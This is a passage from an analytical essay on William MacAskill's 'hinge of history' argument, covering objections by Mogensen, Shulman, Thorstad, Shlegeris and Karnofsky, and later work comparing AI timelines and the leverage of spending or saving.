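Mogensen supposes that there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation. N would then be 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude above the one in a million trillion that MacAskill gets for a galactic future, and about 1,300 times the one in 100 million that he uses for the rest of his argument. Raising 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still require a Bayes factor of about 8,600.

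In March 2020 MacAskill switched to a joint claim that includes a vast future, which weakens the objection. If the other 90% of the probability in Mogensen's example goes to a future of a trillion trillion people, that future adds only 0.9 × 10^−18 to the prior. Almost all the probability Mogensen gains comes from the case in which humanity ends with us, which the joint claim excludes. MacAskill had already told Kiely that a longtermist can set such small populations aside.

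Kiely disagreed, arguing that humanity may soon face a challenge that leads to billions of years of flourishing if people meet it and to extinction if they fail. Those who fail live in a world with a small population, but they had the power to make it a large one.

He is right that a donor should care about such worlds, but they support the hinge claim only if survival is very unlikely. We can call the present decisive if we would be among the most influential of a vast number of people should humanity survive. The probability of HH is then the probability that the present is decisive *and* humanity survives. If humanity has a five in six chance of surviving when the present is decisive, the probability that the present is decisive is only 6/5 of the probability of HH. Someone who thinks that the present is probably decisive but that HH is almost impossible must therefore believe that humanity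 almost certainly won't survive if the present is decisive. Ord does not believe this, since he puts existential risk this century at one in six.

Mogensen therefore shows that HH is a poor statement of Parfit's claim, and that a hinge claim that does not take a vast future as guaranteed has a much higher prior. But his calculation does not change the prior of HH itself.

Mogensen also considers whether MacAskill could get a low prior by looking backwards. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen thinks this does not help. Donors can send money only to the future, and MacAskill holds that people today are more influential than anyone before them. By MacAskill's own rule, that premise of the inductive argument has a very low prior.

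One reader of the Forum post turned the base rates argument against saving. If money can grow for centuries, people alive now are among the first few billion who could ever start such a fund, which would also make them more important than almost everyone who will ever live. Anyone suspicious of the claim that now is the best time to spend should be just as suspicious of the claim that now is an exceptional time to save. MacAskill's definition of influentialness excludes investment, but his practical advice still depends on investment.

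### Mogensen on the inductive argument

Mogensen says it is surprising that influence has grown, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. In a note on Ord's prior, MacAskill plays this down, arguing that the first person ever to live has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person, which is trivial compared with the numbers in HH. Mogensen attributes the surprise to the definition of influence. Much of what past people could achieve depended on the abilities and aims of those who came later, and MacAskill can count that as investment.

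He finds the definition unclear in other ways. MacAskill says that the probabilities behind "expected good" are our own. If so, the ignorance of a European in 1600 should not reduce the expected good she could do, because we can see the value of options that she could not. Her moral errors should not reduce it either, because influentialness concerns what people *can* do, and her errors only make her less likely to choose well.

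Mogensen offers a solution, which he credits to Ben Eggleston and an anonymous referee. We ask what the person would have done if she had tried to do the most good, given her own beliefs, and then value that act using our probabilities. Suppose she could have funded a project that we would value at 10 or one that we would value at 1, and would have picked the second. Her influence is then 1. The solution fits MacAskill's reasoning about the value of information, which already includes a person's chance of choosing well. It also requires us to imagine her aiming to do good specifically by spending, which is an odd aim, but Mogensen does not think this defeats the solution.

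Mogensen regards the line between spending and investing as a deeper problem. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but shaping prevailing values in 1600 as direct spending. These classifications don't strictly contradict each other, because one can persuade people to abolish judicial torture without making them impartial altruists. But Mogensen sees no reason to draw the line there, and he wonders whether giving existing altruists more power would count as spending or investment.

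The natural definition of investing is using resources for the sake of the distant future. A longtermist cannot accept this definition, because everything she does for the long run would then count as investment, and she could not choose between investing and other ways of helping the long run.

A commenter on the Forum post had already suggested a better distinction: preventing extinction helps all later generations directly, while saving helps them mainly through what altruists do at the most influential times. On this view, resources count as invested if they do good mainly through the later decisions of people who share the donor's aims. This test separates a savings fund from work on asteroid deflection, though spreading a moral outlook still fits partly in both categories. MacAskill accepted in the comments that the distinction was not sharp.

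Mogensen's last objection concerns what the argument should compare. A time might count as more influential because spending does more good then, or because the *advantage* of spending over investing is greater then. MacAskill's evidence concerns how much good spending does, but a donor choosing between the two needs to know the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both have risen together:

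| Year | Good done by spending one unit | Good done by investing one unit | Advantage of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1800 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At every date in the table, saving was exactly as good as spending, and the trend gives no reason to expect anything else now. Someone who looks only at the spending column will miss this, expect a figure of 1,000 for the year 2200, and conclude that people today should save.

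The example is coherent only if most of the invested money is lost. A unit of money saved in 1600 and spent in 1800 would do 10 units of good if it kept its value, and more if it earned interest. For saving to have done only 1 unit of good, at least nine-tenths of the money must have been lost. Mogensen is right that a rise in influentialness does not by itself favour saving, but it does if the fund keeps its value. The inductive argument therefore depends on the safety of long-term funds.

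### Shulman on population, pre-emption and crowding

In comments on the Forum post, Carl Shulman challenges the first premise of the inductive argument, that influentialness has been rising. He argues that as the population grows, a given person or sum of money becomes a smaller part of the whole. If people in an intergalactic era outnumber those in the era of the solar system by billions to one, a similar chance of lock-in in each era will not make the later one more influential per unit of resources. Another reader qualified this by saying that influence depends on how small a population is compared with those that follow. A shrinking population would not make each generation more influential than the last, because each would have fewer successors to affect.

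Earlier eras are also more likely to be the hinge of history because humanity's fate may be settled before later ones begin. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that humanity dies out or locks in its values, its fate will almost certainly be settled within a million years. The chance that a decisive event is still to come must therefore fall steeply over the long run.

Shulman's remaining point is that an *extra* unit of resources, whose effect is what influentialness measures, can do more early on, when the best opportunities are still untouched. Eradicating smallpox did far more good per dollar than the global health work available in today's more crowded field. Founding a discipline such as AI safety or population ethics does more per person than making it 1% larger later. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for one more altruist to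 work directly on existential risk. Scientists already knew of the dangers of AI and germ warfare, but hardly anyone was working on either with the long run in mind.

Shulman recognised that the comparison is partly imaginary. There was no longtermist movement in 1960, so one has to imagine at least a small one, and the answer depends on what one assumes it had. The same difficulty arose in discussing the year 1600. Shulman thought that a longtermist then should mostly have invested, but also supported the beginnings of modern science and the Enlightenment. MacAskill doubted that anyone at the time could have known this was a good way to influence the long-run future. Shulman replied that longtermism today is also the philosophy of a small group.

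MacAskill called the points about population and pre-emption "really important" and said he should have included them in the post. In the chapter he uses the population point as an argument *for* HH and leaves pre-emption to Trammell's discount rate. He did not accept that the two points settle the matter, because if people have no idea how to improve the long-run future until they have computers the size of solar systems, their influence until then is close to zero, however small the population is.

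He was also unsure whether he would have chosen to work on AI risk in the 1950s. The futurists of the Foresight Institute concentrated on nanotechnology in the late 1980s, and it turned out to matter less. He agreed with the point about crowding, that founding a field is better than enlarging it, but expected later generations to find new fields to found. If longtermism has died out in 150 years, anyone who has kept a fund going will be alone in funding the neglected problems.

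These replies leave the first premise in doubt for the period since 1960, because the chapter's comparison with 1970 includes the growth of knowledge but not the growth of competition. Shulman's points about population and pre-emption favour the coming centuries over the distant future, which raises the probability of HH, but they do little to separate this decade from the next. His point about crowding matters more for Restricted-HH, because crowding can change within a decade. If the number of longtermists and their wealth grow quickly, money spent now will fund opportunities that later donors will no longer have, but if the movement shrinks, crowding becomes a reason to save.

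## How philosophers have used the paper, and how MacAskill revised his view

As MacAskill noted in the chapter, preventing extinction now is worth far less if the risk stays high for ever. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) works out how much less in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. His result bears directly on the Time of Perils view, but neither this paper nor its later version for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, *High risk, low reward*, cites MacAskill's paper or discusses MacAskill's definition, prior or case for waiting. Each mentions the hinge of history only in a footnote, as a related hypothesis, and refers readers to Parfit and to an earlier paper by Mogensen.

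### When reducing existential risk has great value

Thorstad begins with a Simple Model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and in every century humanity runs the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

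Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, but cannot change the risk in later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century and everything after it, which together are worth v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also leaves them less future to save. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century of human life. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth less the higher one thinks the risk is. It is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%.

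Thorstad looks for changes to the model that would restore the enormous value longtermists usually see in reducing existential risk. Making later centuries more valuable helps, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the Nth century from now is worth N² times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

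A risk that soon falls and stays low does help the pessimist. The table gives Thorstad's figures for a risk of 20% per century that lasts for a given number of centuries and then drops permanently. Each entry is the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
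| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(For two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the prose of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries, but the formula gives 16.) Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first person to do a great deal to survive. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should try to enjoy the time she has.

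Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce the risk enough. A single world government, for example, would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's people has now, and the pessimist needs a much larger change. Settling space would protect people against natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology.

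He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by putting a single entity in control of civilisation. This is a large omission for the hinge debate, because the Value Lock-In view depends on a similar possibility.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Thorstad had asked too much of defenders of the Time of Perils view. The reader argued that humanity's long survival shows the risk used to be low, so anyone who thinks it is high now has already accepted one surprising change, and a fall back to low risk is not obviously more surprising than continued high risk. Another reader replied that if such changes are rare, we should expect the risk to stay where it is, and that nobody can judge whether it will fall without looking closely at technology. The reply seems right, and it makes the omission of AI a more serious problem.

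Thorstad also differs from MacAskill in asking how much good it does to reduce the risk this century, rather than whether a donor would do more good by waiting. Suppose there are five perilous centuries. Seen from today, cutting the risk by a tenth in any one of them raises the chance of reaching safety by the same amount. A donor whose money grows faster than the price of such a cut should therefore wait and fund one in a later century, even if acting now would have enormous value. The Time of Perils view favours spending now only if the period will end before the donor's money has time to grow, or if the best opportunities will disappear.

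### How much evidence the hinge claim needs

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* with a different objection from Ord's. He agreed that living at the hinge would be very surprising, but thought that nearly all of the surprise came from living so early, which anyone who believes that trillions of people will follow us already accepts. If a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive today, then living in the most important century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

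Shlegeris also found it plausible in advance that early times matter more. A small population can die out easily, whereas people in distant star systems would be too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. A civilisation that lasts for a very long time must at some point have made itself safe. He concluded that MacAskill's reasoning, applied consistently, should make us doubt that we are early, perhaps because the future is short or we live in a simulation, rather than doubt that early people have great influence.

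In a comment headed *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, MacAskill admitted that he had stated his argument about priors "quite poorly" because he had not expected people to dispute it. He argued that the prior follows from the Self-Sampling Assumption, so anyone who rejects the prior must also reject the assumption. He also thought it strange to explain everything by a short future when there are many other reasons the present might not be the hinge. People today may be able to do little about the long run, know too little, or have the wrong values.

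This defends the prior, but Shlegeris's main point still stands. One can accept the Self-Sampling Assumption and then take into account that we live early, which is much better established than any forecast about AI. MacAskill does this himself later in the chapter. However, Shlegeris's factor of ten depends on counting centuries. If the hinge claim covers only the million most influential people, a random person alive in the decisive century still has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. Someone with money to give and some knowledge of the risks has a better chance.

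Shlegeris partly accepted the inductive argument. He expected the year in which people build the first superintelligence to matter more than the present one. But he thought influence from extinction risk could not keep rising for long, because the risk must fall towards zero if humanity is to have a very long future. He therefore doubted that the current decade was the most important, but thought the current century might well be. He favoured preparing for particular events a few decades away, for example by building up the field of AI safety, and distinguished this from saving for unknown purposes over perhaps billions of years.

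Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tried to quantify the burden of proof. He was then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill names him in the chapter as a particular influence on it. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and gave it about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it arrived, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about a one-third chance that humans lose control and about a one-sixth chance that their replacements could also build such a civilisation. These figures are close to the 15% to 30% chance he gave of this being the most important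 century.

Karnofsky wrote that the low prior was close to his own biggest past hesitation. If humanity's future is as long as its past, the chance that a given century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million. He then pointed out that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and spacecraft. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a galactic civilisation within the next 10,000 years, each of those hundred centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one.

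MacAskill reaches the same figure in almost the same way. Karnofsky acknowledged that it was about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% takes a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430. That is strong evidence, but tens of thousands of times weaker than the factor of 10 million that MacAskill requires in the chapter. Once both allow for how early we live, they disagree mainly about how strong the evidence on AI is.

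One of the forecasts Karnofsky uses as evidence is based only on how long people have tried to build AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. It gives an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100. As in Ord's use of Laplace's rule, the reasoning is that a few decades of failure are weak evidence that a task will take thousands of years.

A reader objected that transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important one, since several revolutions of the same size might follow. The reader added that earlier centuries might have offered better chances to influence how AI develops. Karnofsky agreed that AI arriving this century and this century being the most important are different claims, and he thought the second less likely. But he expected AI to speed up research so much that many of the later revolutions might also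 happen this century. He thought the effects of earlier centuries on AI were too chaotic for anyone to have predicted. His answer about earlier centuries fits MacAskill's definition of influentialness, which depends on what people know.

### The 2025 interview

In 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, asked MacAskill what he now thought of the hinge of history. MacAskill described two ways of reasoning. Someone taking the "outside view" treats the present as an ordinary time and expects broad trends to continue. Someone taking the "inside view" tries to understand the mechanisms at work, which sometimes shows that the trends must break. MacAskill said he had been informally comparing the two views' predictions, and that the inside view's had been better, since he wrote the piece, which he dated to 2017, although the Forum post is from 2019.

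His main example was COVID-19. In January and February 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth of infections seriously could see that the world was about to change dramatically. He also mentioned predictions of when a vaccine would arrive, the growth of solar power, and the progress that came from scaling up AI. Some people who made these predictions bet money on them and earned far more than the market.

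The record weakens the premise that people reason unreliably about such matters, though it doesn't affect the Self-Sampling Assumption or the prior. MacAskill needs that premise to dismiss the evidence for the hinge claim as a false positive. Some invented numbers show how much reliability can matter. Suppose the fact that we live early has already raised the probability of the hinge claim to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that someone has a 20% chance of reasoning badly about the claim, that bad reasoning makes the present look like the hinge 10% of the time, and that good reasoning does so only if the present is the hinge. If the present looks like the hinge to her, she is about 25 times as likely to be wrong as right. If a good record lowers her chance of reasoning badly to 2%, she is only about twice as likely to be wrong as right, and the hinge claim has a probability of about one in three.

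But if she starts with the chapter's prior of 1 in 100 million, the same improvement would leave her about 200,000 times as likely to be wrong as right. A better record can make the hinge claim credible only to someone who already considers it far more likely than that prior implies.

The record is also limited evidence. MacAskill wished he had kept it more formally, and he listed successes but no failures. His predictions concerned events over months or years, and predicting those is much easier than comparing the present with the whole future. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his current views.

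MacAskill said he also changed his mind because the evidence about AI had become far better. AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers had also documented very rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In the chapter, he had complained that the arguments for the hinge claim mostly did not extrapolate trends. This evidence does involve extrapolating trends, though an argument is still needed to connect growth in computing power with the fate of civilisation.

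He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. Progress towards human-level AI should therefore be unusually fast in this period. This argument matters most for Restricted-HH because, unlike the reasons MacAskill accepted in the chapter, it applies specifically to the present decade. But it doesn't show that a donor can do anything useful about what happens.

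On that question, MacAskill mentioned the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he attended in 2012 and 2013. At the time he thought the work was too speculative to have much effect, but it became enormously influential. He hoped that early work on other neglected problems of advanced AI might be too. This example supports Shulman's view that founding a field can do unusual good, and MacAskill himself underestimated direct work in this case.

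MacAskill now researches the possibility that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. He thinks people can leave many, but not all, of the resulting problems to a later, aligned superintelligence. This is still a choice between acting now and leaving a problem to someone wiser. In the paper, those wiser successors might live centuries from now, but an aligned superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

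### Leverage and AI timelines

MacAskill and Mia Taylor returned to the question of when to do good in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A scenario's "leverage" is the expected impact of a given strategy if that scenario happens. They leave aside how likely each scenario is, which a donor also needs to know.

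The impact of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. On a scale where a near-best future counts as 1, MacAskill estimates that value at 0.044 for a transition in 2027, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045. Taylor's estimates are much higher, at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, but both rate 2035 highest. They worry that an early transition would concentrate power among very few people, and that a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. On MacAskill's figures, a person should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 54% more there than in the 2035 scenario, while on Taylor's figures the threshold is 29%.

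MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums, so they should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in the numbers, and say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

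Many of the considerations also appear in the debate about saving. Longer timelines give people more time to increase their resources and learn what to do, but governments and other donors may take the best opportunities in the meantime. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 7.5 over the nine years to 2035. MacAskill's original example of a fund that grows 17,000-fold over two centuries does not apply to a comparison that ends in 2045.

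Leverage also differs from influentialness, which excludes investment. Leverage includes the growth of resources before the critical period and depends on the strategy a person follows. A donor can choose when to spend her money but not when AI will automate research, so she can use leverage to decide which scenario to prepare for. To decide how much to spend this year, she would also need to use the probability of each scenario.
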